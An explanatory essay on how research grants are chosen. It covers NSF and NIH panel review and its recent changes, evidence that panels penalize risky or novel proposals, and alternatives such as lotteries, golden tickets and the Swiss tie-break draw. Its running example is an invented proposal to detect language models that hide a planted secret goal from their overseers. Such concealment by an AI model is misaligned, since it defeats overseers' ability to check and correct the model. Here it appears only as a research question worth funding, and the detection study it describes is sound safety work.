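# Grant lotteries, golden tickets and fast grants as alternatives to consensus panel review

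## How does panel review choose research proposals, and what would replace it?

Governments pay for a large share of basic research through competitive grants. Researchers write proposals, other researchers judge them, and an agency funds the ones rated best. The usual method is consensus panel review, in which several experts score each proposal and the decision follows their average score or the view they agree on. Two big US funders, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), work roughly like this.

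The method has serious defenders. The National Science Board, which governs NSF, set up a commission on merit review in 2022, and the board's *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026) concludes that open competition with expert review is "the best method for awarding funds". Most critics also want experts to read the proposals, but they object to the way an agency then reduces several expert opinions to one yes or no. Four alternatives come up often: grant lotteries, golden tickets, fast grants and focused research organizations. Each changes a different part of the process, so it helps to follow one proposal through the current process first.

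### A proposal to follow

In an invented proposal, two university computer scientists want to know whether a language model can hide a goal from its overseers, and whether an inspector could find that goal by examining the model's internal computations instead of its answers. They plan to train a batch of small models, plant a secret goal in half of them, and give them all to a second team that doesn't know which ones have it. If the second team identifies the altered models, the researchers will argue that the same technique could one day check far more capable systems. They request $600,000 over three years.

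This hidden-goals proposal is a speculative AI safety proposal, meaning one that aims to reduce severe risks from advanced AI and rests on premises or methods that experts do not yet agree on.

Suppose three people review the proposal. The first studies the internals of language models and loves it, because she thinks watching a model's behavior can never settle whether it is concealing a goal, so somebody has to try looking inside. The second works on computer security, likes the blind test, and has some quibbles about the budget. The third is a machine-learning theorist who thinks a goal that researchers plant in a small model may look nothing like a goal that arises by itself in a large one. If so, the team could do everything it promises and still learn nothing about the systems it cares about. The theorist's objection is a fair one, since NSF asks reviewers whether a plan includes a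 way to assess its own success.

All three reviewers read the proposal correctly. The first and third disagree about a premise, and three years of work on small models won't settle it. The proposal is therefore divisive, meaning that some reviewers rate it very high and others low.

### From submission to signature

The team responds to a published call, and NSF gives applicants at least 90 days to apply. The proposal goes to a program officer, the agency employee who runs a funding program and recommends awards after seeing the reviews. The program officer checks that the proposal is complete and follows the rules, and can return it without review if it fails either check.

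Then the program officer looks for reviewers. Ad hoc reviewers read a proposal alone and send in a written opinion. Panelists read a batch of proposals and meet to discuss them. Both groups judge proposals on intellectual merit, which is the potential to advance knowledge, and broader impacts, which is the potential to benefit society. Each reviewer writes comments and gives a grade from Excellent to Poor.

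The two criteria don't count equally in practice. In a National Science Board survey, 61% of the NSF staff who answered said they put more weight on intellectual merit. Nearly all (96%) found it clear how to assess intellectual merit, but only a little more than half found it clear how to assess broader impacts. This is a disadvantage for the hidden-goals team, because its best argument, that society might avoid a harm, falls under broader impacts.

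NSF's internal manual used to require three reviews per proposal, and program officers had to justify any exception in writing. NSF's leadership cut the minimum to two and dropped the written justification in a staff memorandum, *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (December 1, 2025). An NSF employee with the right expertise and no conflict of interest may supply one of the two reviews, but only in "rare circumstances", when the search for outside reviewers has not found enough.

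The public version is looser. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), the notice that put the change into force on December 8, explains it as allowing one internal review. The rule text itself calls for "at least two reviewers, which can be conducted internally by NSF staff", and a literal reader could take that to mean both. (Anyone who looks up the process on the agency's website may still find the old figure of three external reviewers. The notice overrides it.)

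NSF changed its review requirements because of its workload. A 43-day government shutdown had left a backlog of unreviewed proposals and canceled panels. By late February 2026, NSF had only 65 percent of the staff it had employed a year earlier (Cobb, 2026, *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review*). Some critics worry that thinner review will make the agency worse at picking the best proposals (McKenzie, 2026, *NSF changes grant review requirements*).

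The same memorandum reduced the role of the panel meeting. Before a panel meets, the program officer can triage proposals, setting aside those that need no discussion. Program officers could already decline low-scoring proposals this way, and the leadership now strongly encourages them to do so. The memorandum also introduced a "high" triage, in which the program officer recommends an award based on the written reviews alone. Panelists can no longer ask the panel to discuss a proposal that the program officer has set aside.

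That last change is small, but it matters for the hidden-goals proposal. A panelist who strongly supported the proposal could once at least make the panel discuss it, but now that happens only if the program officer wants a discussion. When a panel does discuss a proposal, the written summary should normally be at most five sentences, including a note of any significant disagreement.

*National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*, from COSSA, a consortium of social science associations, summarizes the new rules as making panel review optional. NSF's biology directorate still reserves panel discussion for proposals with variable scores, according to *Washington Update*, a newsletter from FASEB, a federation of biology societies, but computer science proposals go to a different directorate.

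Reviewers advise the program officer, who weighs their advice against the rest of the program's portfolio. The officer may favor a proposal because it takes a different approach to an important question, builds capacity in a new area, or is high-risk but could transform a field. NSF tells applicants that a proposal can be funded without straight Excellent ratings and declined despite having them. So a sympathetic program officer could already rescue the hidden-goals proposal, but is not required to.

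The recommendation goes to a division director, who normally gives the final scientific approval. The agency's Chief Science Officer must then sign off, after checking the award against a presidential order on grant oversight, a step the NSF memorandum left in place. Finally, a grants officer in a separate division reviews the business and financial side, and is the only person in the chain who can commit money. NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions* sets a target of six months for telling applicants the result. Unsuccessful applicants receive the reviews and may revise and resubmit. Many do, and researchers submit an average of 2.3 proposals for every award they receive.

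Some of this may soon change again, because NSF is replacing its whole rulebook. *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reported that the new text was still a proposal on December 4, 2026. Under the current guide, the division or office gives scientific approval. The first draft of the new guide gave that role to a "supervisory senior scientist" and unspecified senior staff. NSCA (2026), an alliance of natural science collections, objected to this vagueness in an agency that makes roughly 8,300 awards a year. The revised draft keeps the new title but ties it to program leaders with authority over program funds. FASEB's *Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology* (2026) welcomed that change and the draft's reaffirmation of merit review. For now, the 2024 guide and its December 2025 supplement apply.

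### Where consensus comes in

Consensus enters this process through the averaging of scores, the discussion, and the cut-off where the money runs out. All three are somewhat loosely defined at NSF because program officers have so much discretion, while NIH relies more on arithmetic.

NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes how the agency's panels score applications. At least three assigned reviewers write critiques and score each application from 1 to 9, where 1 is best. The panel generally discusses only the applications whose average score is in the top half. After the discussion, every panel member scores the application, including those who wrote no critique, and NIH averages all the scores into one number.

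Averaging can hurt a proposal that divides reviewers. As an illustration, if Excellent counts as 5 and Poor as 1 on NSF's scale, the hidden-goals proposal gets 5, 4 and 2, for an average of about 3.7. It loses to a solid, unsurprising rival that gets three 4s. NSF doesn't bind its program officers to such a calculation, but it shows how the theorist's doubt can offset the first reviewer's enthusiasm. This is sensible for a funder that wants few failures, but one that would accept several failures in exchange for one big success may find the 5 the most useful score.

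The cut from three reviews to two makes the outcome depend more on which reviewers had time to read the proposals. If the program officer recruits the first two reviewers, the hidden-goals proposal averages 4.5 and beats its rival, which averages 4 with any pair. With the first and third reviewers it averages 3.5, and with the second and third it averages 3. So fewer reviews don't systematically hurt divisive proposals, at least in this toy case.

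In discussion, however, the first reviewer has to persuade people, some of whom know the proposal only from the meeting, while the theorist only has to make them uneasy. Sometimes this is the right outcome, because a group can catch a flaw that an enthusiast has explained away. Researchers have studied how much panels actually penalize risk.

The third point is the cut-off. Many NIH institutes used to set a payline, a score beyond which they would not normally fund. Since November 2025 NIH has been moving its institutes away from paylines, saying they put too much emphasis on the numbers. At NSF the program officer decides where to draw the line. However an agency sets the cut-off, the gap between the last proposal funded and the first one rejected can be much smaller than the disagreement among reviewers of a single proposal. The hidden-goals proposal trails its rival by a third of a grade,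 while its own reviewers are three grades apart.

### The four alternatives

NSF now wants to try some of these alternatives. In September 2026 Stone, the official running the agency, promised experiments with review methods that could find ideas "too divisive for committee consensus" (*NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, 2026). In October NSF announced an Office of Metascience to test such methods. Metascience is the empirical study of how research is funded, organized and evaluated.

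In a grant lottery, reviewers still judge every proposal. Those that meet a set standard, the screening threshold, enter a pool, and a random draw decides which of them get money. This is called partial randomization because the draw settles only part of the outcome. Some funders add a bypass, which funds the top-rated proposals directly and leaves the draw for the ones in the middle. The hidden-goals proposal would have the same chance in the draw as its steadier rival if the threshold were 3.5, but it would not enter the pool if the threshold were 4.

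A golden ticket lets one reviewer, usually once per round, get a proposal funded despite the panel's doubts. In effect, the funder judges that proposal by its highest score instead of its mean, so the hidden-goals proposal counts as a 5 despite the theorist's lower score. The once-per-round limit makes using the ticket a sign of strong support, because the reviewer can't then use it on another proposal. Stone also hopes this independence will attract better reviewers, and says every project must still meet a standard of scientific rigor.

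A fast grant has a very short application and a decision within days or a few weeks. NSF already offers two similar kinds of grant, RAPID for urgent research and EAGER for early, exploratory work, and its own staff review both without outside experts. The NSF notice of December 2025 raised the maximum to $300,000 for a RAPID grant and $400,000 for an EAGER grant. Stone has since promised more short grants, with applications of a few pages and quick answers. The calls worth over $1.5 billion that NSF released in August 2026 include some rapid, short-term funding. The hidden-goals team might use a fast grant to build its first ten models and see whether anyone can tell them apart, before asking a panel to fund the other two and a half years.

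Funders can also change the kind of recipient by supporting a focused research organization (FRO), a nonprofit team with full-time staff, set up for a limited time to remove one defined scientific bottleneck. NSF announced its version, the X-Labs initiative, in May 2026, for organizations with a fixed lifespan and a defined objective. Two professors and their students could run the hidden-goals experiment, but they would struggle to build and maintain hundreds of doctored models as a test set for every other group in the field. That work is closer to engineering and might suit an FRO. Someone still has to decide which bottleneck deserves an organization, though, and experts can disagree about that as easily as about a grant.

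## Do review panels reject risky and divisive ideas?

All four alternatives assume that panels reject proposals funders should want. This is hard to check, though many scientists think it is obvious. NIH doesn't release rejected applications, and it destroys individual scores to protect reviewers' confidentiality. NSF also restricts access to its scores. Researchers have therefore had to rely on renewals, experiments and records from a few funders that are more open.

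### Risky grants at NIH

The largest body of evidence comes from grant renewals. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) asked whether researchers who took more risk in one funding cycle were less likely to get the next. They followed 103,164 cycles of the NIH's R01, the standard grant for an independent biomedical lab, between 1980 and 2015. When an R01 runs out, the researcher can compete for another cycle, and about 45% of the cycles led to one.

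Researchers don't agree on how to measure risk in science, so the study used four measures, all based on the papers each grant produced. It also adjusted for the researcher's age, citations, past funding and institution, and for the review panel.

| Measure | A grant counts as risky if | Renewal rate, riskiest tenth against safest tenth | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme tail outcomes | its papers include both a big hit and a flop, judged by citations | 9.5 points lower | 20.5% |
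| Disruption | later authors cite one of its papers but ignore the older work behind it | 11.1 points lower | 24.4% |
| Pivoting | its papers combine topics the researcher had not combined in the previous five years | 6.9 points lower | 15.2% |
| Standing out | its papers combine topics that no other grant before the same panel combines | 4.0 points lower | 9.5% |

The riskiest tenth of grants fared worse than the middle on all four measures, but the safest tenth fared better than the middle by a larger margin. For disruption, the safest grants were 8.9 points above the middle and the riskiest were 2.2 points below it. NIH panels seem to have favored safe projects more than they penalized risky ones.

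Renewals also differ from first applications because the panel can see what the last grant produced, while the hidden-goals team has nothing to show yet. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that the true penalty is probably larger, because the riskiest ideas failed at the first application or never reached NIH. That is plausible, but they can't show it with their data. They also don't claim that risk taking caused the lower renewal rates, only that the two are correlated.

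My main doubt about the measures is that they infer risk from results. A researcher who planned something ordinary and had one bad paper can look like a risk-taker. In a revised version, Azoulay and Greenblatt define risk as a choice made beforehand. That is the right definition, but nobody can tell which papers will succeed until they are out.

A real penalty might still be sensible, since a public funder has to answer for its failures. Azoulay and Greenblatt give two reasons to think it is too large. The penalty tends to be steeper for new investigators and in novel areas, where a panel knows least and exploration should be worth most. And among the grants that NIH renewed, the riskier ones went on to earn more citations in patents, as one would expect if they had faced a stricter standard. But a higher average among renewed grants doesn't prove that the risky grants NIH narrowly turned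 down would also have done well. For extreme tail outcomes, the pattern reverses after adjusting for productivity in the first grant cycle.

### Novelty is a separate question

Panels rewarded novelty in the same data, by about as much as they penalized risk. The two often come apart. When two researchers proposed in the 1980s that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, the idea was novel and most doctors disbelieved it, but the test was simple: look for the bacterium in patients. (One of the two also swallowed some.)

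Other evidence suggests that reviewers do penalize novelty. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) had 142 medical faculty members evaluate 150 randomly assigned research proposals. An increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowered a proposal's ranking by 4.5 percentile points. The European Commission set up the European Research Council to fund high-risk work, but *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* reports that applicants with a record of highly novel papers were less likely to win its grants, especially early in their careers.

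The most useful evidence on panels comes from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private funder whose reviewers score proposals alone before a panel has to agree on which to fund. *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) describes an analysis of ten years of its proposals. Individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the panel met, novel proposals were slightly less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same average score. The gap was 1.5 to 2 percentage points, when the overall success rate was 21.4%.

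These results are not fully consistent. One possible reason is that everyone in the NIH data had already convinced a panel once, so the novelty left in the sample may be the kind that panels are comfortable with. Agency staff can be cautious too. NSF once ran a program for risky research in which staff made the decisions without outside reviewers, and they routinely spent only a small part of the money available.

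### What a weakness does to a score

In *Peer review* (2022), Gallo and Schmaling gave 605 experienced reviewers short summaries of two invented proposals. The summaries were written as if by a colleague on an NIH panel. One proposal had no weaknesses. The other came in three versions, with a risky plan, an inexperienced leader, or both, and each version included the same praise for the proposal's importance and originality.

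When a proposal had an inexperienced leader, 65% of reviewers scored it below the flawless version. The figure was 79% for a risky plan and 88% for both. These lower scores are unsurprising and arguably correct, because the risky versions offered no larger payoff. Reviewers' ratings of importance and originality also had less influence on the overall score when a proposal carried a risk, which is more worrying.

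The wording may explain part of that. As Gallo and Schmaling acknowledge, the summaries described the danger precisely (toxic side effects in the first stage would ruin the later ones) but the benefit vaguely. Real proposals often have the same imbalance, though. The theorist can name exactly what might go wrong with the hidden-goals experiment, while its supporters can only describe in general terms a future harm that society might avoid.

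The reviewers never saw or discussed a full proposal, and few of those invited took part. Still, the pattern matches what Franzoni and Veugelers report from actual scores, in which a proposal's approach and methods count roughly twice as much as its potential impact.

### How much is disagreement worth?

Riskier projects also got more varied scores in the mock reviews, so a funder that wants risky work will often have to fund projects that reviewers disagree about. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) tested whether scientists would accept that. They asked 313 biomedical researchers with NIH grants to rank projects, four at a time. Each project came with a real abstract, thirty invented reviewer scores, and the average and spread of those scores. If the researchers shared NIH's approach, only the average would matter to them.

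The average score mattered most to the researchers, who were 18 percentage points more likely to choose a project if its average was one standard deviation higher. They also favored projects with more disagreement over the score. An increase of one standard deviation in the variance of scores made them 1.8 percentage points more likely to choose a project. They would give up 0.1 points of average score, on a nine-point scale, for each extra unit of variance.

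The bonus for disagreement is large enough to bring the hidden-goals proposal roughly level with its steady rival. Converted to a nine-point scale where 9 is best, the proposal's grades are 9, 7 and 3, which average 6.3, while its rival gets 7. The bonus adds 0.6 or 0.9 points, depending on which standard variance formula one uses for three scores.

The researchers gave no extra credit to projects whose scores split into two opposing groups. Those who worked closest to a project's topic liked disagreement most, and those furthest from the topic hardly cared about it. In a second experiment, 250 other researchers built a portfolio and then had to cut one project. They tended to cut a disputed one, but they didn't add disputed projects when the budget grew.

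Carson and colleagues applied these preferences to four sets of review scores. This changed about 5% of the funded projects, or 10% when they used the preferences of the closest experts. The results show what scientists would choose, but not whether the disputed projects would have produced better science.

There is less evidence on what happens to divisive proposals in practice. Carson and colleagues cite Jerrim and de Vries (2020), who found that one negative review cuts a proposal's chance of funding from around 55% to around 25%, even when its other reviews are good. In Carson and colleagues' own experiment, where people chose alone from a sheet of numbers, good and bad scores had roughly equal weight. Panel discussion may therefore account for some of a bad review's effect on funding.

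### Noise and bias

The hidden-goals proposal might fail because it happened to get the wrong reviewers, or because any reviewers would have rejected it. The first problem is noise, where reviewers differ at random. The second is bias, where they lean the same way, for instance against novelty.

A common measure of noise is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in a funding round's scores that comes from differences between proposals rather than between reviewers. If it is 1, a different set of reviewers would give the same scores, and if it is 0, a proposal's score depends entirely on who read it.

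The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* reports a trial in which applicants reviewed each other's proposals. The correlation was 0.4 with three reviewers and 0.7 with nine. So with three reviewers, more than half the variation in average scores was unrelated to the proposals.

A standard formula connects the two figures. If one reviewer's scores have a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* reviewers' scores has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). The British numbers fit an *r* of about 0.18, close to the 0.15 that Gallo and Schmaling found among their reviewers. With two reviewers, the formula gives about 0.3. If NSF's reviewers are about as reliable as the British ones, which is far from certain, the agency's cut from three reviews to two made its average scores noticeably less reliable. Reaching 0.9 would take about forty reviewers, and Wonkhe's *Metascience comes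 of age* notes that even nine are exceptionally hard to find.

More reviewers may not settle the matter. Stafford, in *Distributed Peer Review* (2025), describes a similar trial at the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder. Its analysis suggested that no number of extra reviews would produce a stable ranking. Stafford guesses that reviewers apply different standards, with some caring most about methods and others about impact or the chance of failure. This fits the hidden-goals reviewers well. The theorist is applying a different standard, so a fourth opinion wouldn't cancel out that judgment as it might a random error.

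Bias is worse in one respect, because adding reviewers who share it makes the panel's average score more consistent but can also make the panel more likely to reject a deserving proposal. Suppose a novel proposal deserves a 4.2 and the cut-off is 4, but every reviewer unconsciously takes off half a grade, so that scores would average 3.7. If individual scores vary around 3.7 with a standard deviation of one grade, the proposal has about a 30% chance of clearing the cut-off with three reviewers and about an 18% chance with nine.

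So a funder needs to know whether its reviewers' scores are noisy or its reviewers share a dislike of novelty. More reviewers reduce noise, and by using a lottery a funder at least acknowledges that some proposals are too close to rank (though the UK Metascience Unit thinks the evidence for lotteries is still too weak to call them highly effective). Neither changes a shared dislike of novelty. To counter that, a funder has to change who reviews, what it asks them, or whose opinion counts. Hulkes, Brophy and Steyn, in *Reliability, bias and randomisation in peer review* (2025), also examine reliability and bias separately in their simulations, and argue that funders pay too little attention to how a lottery affects reliability.

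### Do the scores predict anything?

The best evidence for panels is that their scores predict results to some degree. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, examined more than 130,000 funded R01 grants. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even after they adjusted for the researcher's record and institution. That adjustment should have removed most of the relationship if panels were only rewarding famous names.

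Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed the data for grants that scored in the top 20% and found that their scores poorly predicted which would be more productive. Both findings can be true, since panels may be good at spotting weak proposals and poor at ranking strong ones. But a funder that can fund only one proposal in ten must make most of its difficult choices among the strong ones.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of whether panels are biased against novel ideas. Novel papers take longer to collect citations and vary more in how many they get, so the scientists who cite papers could share the panel's conservative taste. If they do, a panel's scores can predict citations and still be biased.

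The premise behind the reforms would be in doubt if a funder backed a large group of risky or divisive proposals alongside its usual choices, waited ten years or more, and found no extra breakthroughs to make up for the extra failures. It would also be in doubt if the penalty for such proposals disappeared once researchers could see complete applications and individual scores, including those of rejected applicants. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, notes that researchers have hardly tested how funders should combine individual reviews into decisions, which is the step that lotteries and golden tickets change.

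## How does a grant lottery work, and when does the Swiss National Science Foundation draw lots?

If panels can spot weak proposals but can't rank the strong ones, a funder could use panels to reject the weak ones and a lottery to choose among the rest. Fang and Casadevall (2016) proposed this for NIH in *Research Funding*. A computer would draw at random from the applications with merit until the money ran out.

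They suggest that an agency that can fund 10% of its applications might put the top 20 to 30% in the lottery pool, giving each a chance of between one in three and one in two. Reviewers would write critiques only for the applications they rejected, and wouldn't need to meet to argue over rankings. An application that lost could enter the next draw four months later without a rewrite, though each researcher could have only one application per draw. New investigators could have a separate lottery with better odds.

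Letting losing applications re-enter the next draw lowers the odds for each application. Suppose 25 of every 100 applications qualify and 10 win. The other 15 join the next round's 25, and the odds fall from 40% to 25%. To limit the drop, the agency would have to raise the standard or restrict how often an application can re-enter.

Fang and Casadevall worry most about bias. A good proposal can survive one hostile reviewer when an agency funds half its applications, but often can't when it funds only 10%. They also cite an Australian analysis in which 59% of funded grants could have missed out because of random variation in scores. They conclude that the existing system is "in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random".

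I think that goes too far. In the Australian data, about four in ten winners would have won with any set of reviewers, so the selection was far from random. The figures suggest drawing lots among mid-ranked applications and funding the top-ranked ones without a draw.

In *Funding by Lottery*, a published reply, Barnett (2016) praised the arguments but noted that only one agency, New Zealand's Health Research Council, had dared to try a lottery. Barnett thought this was because agency staff and politicians find lotteries unpalatable.

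### What the draw decides

More funders have tried lotteries since, using different designs. *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation* (Feliciani, Luo and Shankar, 2024) sorts these designs by how much they leave to chance.

| Design | What the draw decides | Some funders that have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Tie-break | which of several equally rated proposals at the funding line get the last awards | Swiss National Science Foundation, Research Council of Norway |
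| Lottery with bypass | some of the awards, after the panel has funded its favorites directly | Volkswagen Foundation, Austrian Science Fund |
| Lottery among all fundable proposals | every award, among proposals that reach the screening threshold | Health Research Council of New Zealand, British Academy |
| Full lottery | every award, with no review | none |

The hidden-goals proposal does badly in a tie-break because its average score is lower than its rival's. With a bypass, its chance depends on how many awards the panel makes before the draw. Horbach, Tijdink and Bouter (2022), in *Partial lottery can make grant allocation more fair, more efficient*, prefer the bypass, but want funders to set both cut-offs in advance and keep the directly funded group small. They would let a losing application re-enter once.

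In a newer German design, the draw comes first and reviewers read only the proposals that win it. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) also reports lower estimated costs, though the data are observational.

Feliciani and colleagues compared the designs in a computer simulation. Each of 100 invented proposals has a reference score, which is what its panel would give with unlimited time and knowledge. The panel's actual score adds random error and a bias toward some irrelevant trait, such as the applicant's gender. The simulation then runs each design over and over on the same proposals and measures three things:

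- accuracy, or how closely funding follows the reference scores
- freedom from bias, or how little funding follows the irrelevant trait
- evenness, or how widely the awards spread when the selection is repeated

Lotteries that relied more on chance generally produced less accurate, less biased and more even results. A tie-break lottery was almost identical to ordinary panel review in accuracy and bias, so Feliciani and colleagues asked why a funder would adopt something so controversial for so little difference.

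Results varied most under the bypass design. They resembled those of ordinary review when the draw decided 10% of the awards, and those of a lottery among all fundable proposals when it decided 90%. Feliciani and colleagues found no published justification for any funder's choice of share. When they made competition tougher, by funding a quarter of proposals instead of half and raising the threshold, screening mattered more, and a lottery among fundable proposals was clearly more accurate than a full lottery.

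The overall pattern is close to inevitable, because a draw ignores the scores and so loses accuracy whenever they carry information. In this simulation, accuracy means agreement with what the same panel would think on a better day. If the theorist would still reject the hidden-goals proposal after a year of reading, the theorist's low score doesn't count as an error.

### The Swiss trial

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), the country's main public research funder, first drew lots for Postdoc.Mobility, a fellowship that sends recent PhDs abroad for up to two years. The trial ran from 2018 to 2020, according to SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker* (2021). SNSF expected a surge in applications and had to change its process anyway. Its panels also repeatedly had to choose between proposals near the cut-off that they couldn't tell apart, and staff feared that irrelevant considerations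 would determine which ones they chose.

SNSF's Marco Bieri describes the steps in an interview, *Using lotteries to allocate research funding* (Trentacosti, 2021). Two reviewers score each proposal independently. SNSF funds the clearly outstanding proposals and rejects the clearly weak ones without discussion, and the panel discusses and ranks the rest. The committee that governs the panel, rather than the panel itself, then sets the cut-off and decides whether to draw lots among any proposals near it.

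For the draw, staff write each proposal's number on a slip of paper, put each slip in an opaque capsule, and place the capsules in a clear bowl. Someone is filmed taking the capsules out one at a time, and the order becomes the ranking. Every applicant in the draw gets a letter that mentions it, so unsuccessful applicants learn that SNSF considered their work good enough to fund. The procedure also has a legal purpose, since Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that random decisions must be transparent and credible.

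According to Bieri, applicants asked mostly technical questions and none objected to the idea. Panel members were warier, and some worried about the SNSF's reputation, but they came to trust the procedure as they used it.

In 2021 SNSF allowed draws in all its funding schemes for cases that are too close to call. It describes drawing lots as a last resort and uses it sparingly. In March 2021, when it first drew lots for ordinary project grants in mathematics, natural sciences and engineering, the draw involved 9 of 278 proposals, or about 3%, though that is only one round in one division.

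### From scores to a draw

"Too close to call" is vague enough for a committee to stretch, so SNSF wanted a rule for identifying the proposals that belong in the draw. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021) developed one in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, and SNSF introduced it in 2022, according to the Center for Reproducible Science's *Rethinking the research funding allocation process*.

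Panel members score proposals from 1 to 6, and most members score most proposals. The model assumes that each score is a sum:

score = average of all scores + quality of the proposal + leniency of the reviewer + noise

Because reviewers score many of the same proposals, the model can estimate how strict each reviewer is. If one reviewer gives everything half a point less than her colleagues, the model adds roughly half a point to her scores. The correction matters most when a strict reviewer doesn't score some of the proposals.

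The model is Bayesian, meaning it starts with loose assumptions about how much proposals and reviewers vary and updates them with the actual scores. It then produces thousands of plausible sets of quality estimates for the proposals, each of which implies a ranking. A proposal's expected rank is its average position across these rankings. For proposal *i*, this equals 1 plus the sum, over every other proposal *k*, of the probability that *k* is at least as good as *i*.

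The same rankings also show how certain a position is. SNSF uses a 50% interval, which covers the middle half of a proposal's positions. Suppose a panel has five proposals and money for two, and the model gives these invented results:

| Proposal | Chance of being 1st / 2nd / 3rd / 4th / 5th | Expected rank | 50% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% / 9% / 3% / 0% / 0% | 1.15 | 1 to 1 |
| B | 8% / 46% / 36% / 10% / 0% | 2.48 | 2 to 3 |
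| C | 4% / 35% / 40% / 21% / 0% | 2.78 | 2 to 3 |
| D | 0% / 10% / 21% / 59% / 10% | 3.69 | 3 to 4 |
| E | 0% / 0% / 0% / 10% / 90% | 4.90 | 5 to 5 |

With two awards, the provisional funding line is 2.48, the expected rank of the second-best proposal, B. A's interval lies entirely on the better side of the line, so SNSF funds A. The intervals of D and E lie entirely on the worse side, so SNSF rejects them. The intervals of B and C both contain 2.48, so SNSF draws lots between them for the one remaining award. If there had been money for both, SNSF would have funded them without a draw.

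A wider interval would put more proposals in the draw. With a 90% interval, D's range stretches from 2 to 5, and B, C and D compete for the one award. Heyard and colleagues call the 50% interval a "political choice" that keeps the draws small. A proposal that SNSF rejects without a draw may therefore still be too close to the funding line for the scores to place it below the line with much confidence.

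Heyard and colleagues applied the rule to real scores from early 2020. In the fellowship scheme, three of the five panels would have needed no draw. In each of the other two, one for medicine and one for the other sciences and engineering, four proposals would have competed for two awards. In total, 8 of the 79 proposals that the panels discussed would have entered a draw. In *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) applied the Swiss rule to 353 project proposals from the same year. Only 3.7% would have entered the draw, or about 13 proposals for 7 awards.

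The Bayesian model's main benefit may be a modest improvement in ranking, which a funder could get without drawing lots. In a simulation with 50 proposals and ten reviewers, ranking by simple averages put proposals about 2.1 places from their true position, by a standard measure of error, and the Bayesian ranking reduced this to about 1.9.

The model also can't correct a bias that all reviewers share, such as a dislike of novelty, because it only compares reviewers with each other. Several of its developers worked for the SNSF, and they present it as an aid to judgment that shouldn't be the only basis for a decision.

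### Does a draw throw information away?

B is a little better than C in the table, but the draw gives them the same chance. Some critics consider this a basic flaw in lotteries, because a draw can fund proposals that the reviewers thought were not the best. Feliciani and colleagues cite Bedessem (2020) for this objection, among others.

Goldberg and colleagues proved the objection mathematically. If a funder trusts its statistical model completely, some fixed choice does at least as well, on average, as a random one. This is because the expected result of a draw is an average over its possible outcomes, and the best of those outcomes can't be worse than the average.

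In the example, B has a 54% chance of truly being among the top two (8% plus 46%), and C has a 39% chance. If SNSF funds A and B, it funds 1.51 of the two best proposals on average, compared with about 1.44 if it funds A and draws lots between B and C. By SNSF's own model, each draw slightly reduces the number of the best proposals it can expect to fund.

Horbach and colleagues reply that panels can't reliably rank fundable proposals anyway, so a lottery only makes the existing element of chance explicit. This doesn't adequately answer the proof, because even a weak signal is better than none. The case for a lottery depends on how much information the scores contain at the point where the funder draws lots.

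Review scores seem to say more about the quality of rejected work than supporters of wide lotteries suggest. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, studied 10,625 papers rejected by a machine-learning conference. Wang picked those with the highest average review scores and compared their later citations with what a random draw would have given. The picked papers ranked 6.6 to 10.7 percentile points higher, depending on how many he picked. He couldn't find citation records for three in ten of the rejected papers, and conference papers aren't grant proposals. Still, this is evidence against drawing lots among everything a panel turned down.

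Wang's draw covered all the rejected papers, though, while SNSF's covers only near-ties. The best evidence on near-ties comes from a US heart-research institute that briefly had extra stimulus money. It funded 165 grants whose scores would normally have ruled them out, along with 458 that met the usual standard. According to Wang's literature review, there was no clear difference in citations per dollar between the two groups. That doesn't prove they were equally good, but it suggests that a funder loses little by drawing lots near the funding cutoff.

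The SNSF says it also draws lots to stop panels from settling close calls on prejudice. But a fixed rule of funding the proposal with the better score, here B with 2.48 over C with 2.78, would end the discussion just as well. The draw is better than that rule only if the proposals are exactly tied or the scores themselves are biased. If the scores are biased, the draw gives C a 50% chance of funding instead of none.

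I think the strongest reply comes from Goldberg and colleagues, who argue that a funder shouldn't trust the model that much. Reviewers' habits are more complicated than a fixed amount of leniency, and simple models of them have often performed poorly in practice. Their alternative, MERIT, uses only the model's intervals. If two intervals overlap, either proposal might be better. The funder then picks the probabilities that do best in the worst case, which is the true ranking that would make its choices look worst.

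In the example, MERIT funds A and gives B, C and D a one-third chance each, because D's interval meets those of B and C at rank 3. If D is in fact second best, MERIT may still fund it, whereas the Swiss rule cannot. But if the table's probabilities are right, MERIT funds 1.31 of the top two on average, compared with 1.44 for the Swiss draw.

The difference was smaller in more realistic simulations, built on the kind of model SNSF uses. MERIT did about as well as the Swiss rule on average, but in the worst case the share of the best proposals it selected was up to 0.19 higher. A funder therefore has a good reason to draw lots if it doubts its own model, but otherwise needs another reason, such as saving time.

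### Jumps in the odds

Goldberg and colleagues also found a flaw in the Swiss rule: adding an award can lower some proposals' chances. In the 2020 data, increasing the number of awards from 89 to 90 would have cut some proposals' chances from 75% to 52%. An extra award moves the funding line, and the new line can cross many more proposals' intervals, so the lottery pool grows faster than the number of awards. MERIT has the same flaw. Goldberg and colleagues prove that no method can both always avoid it and do best in the worst case.

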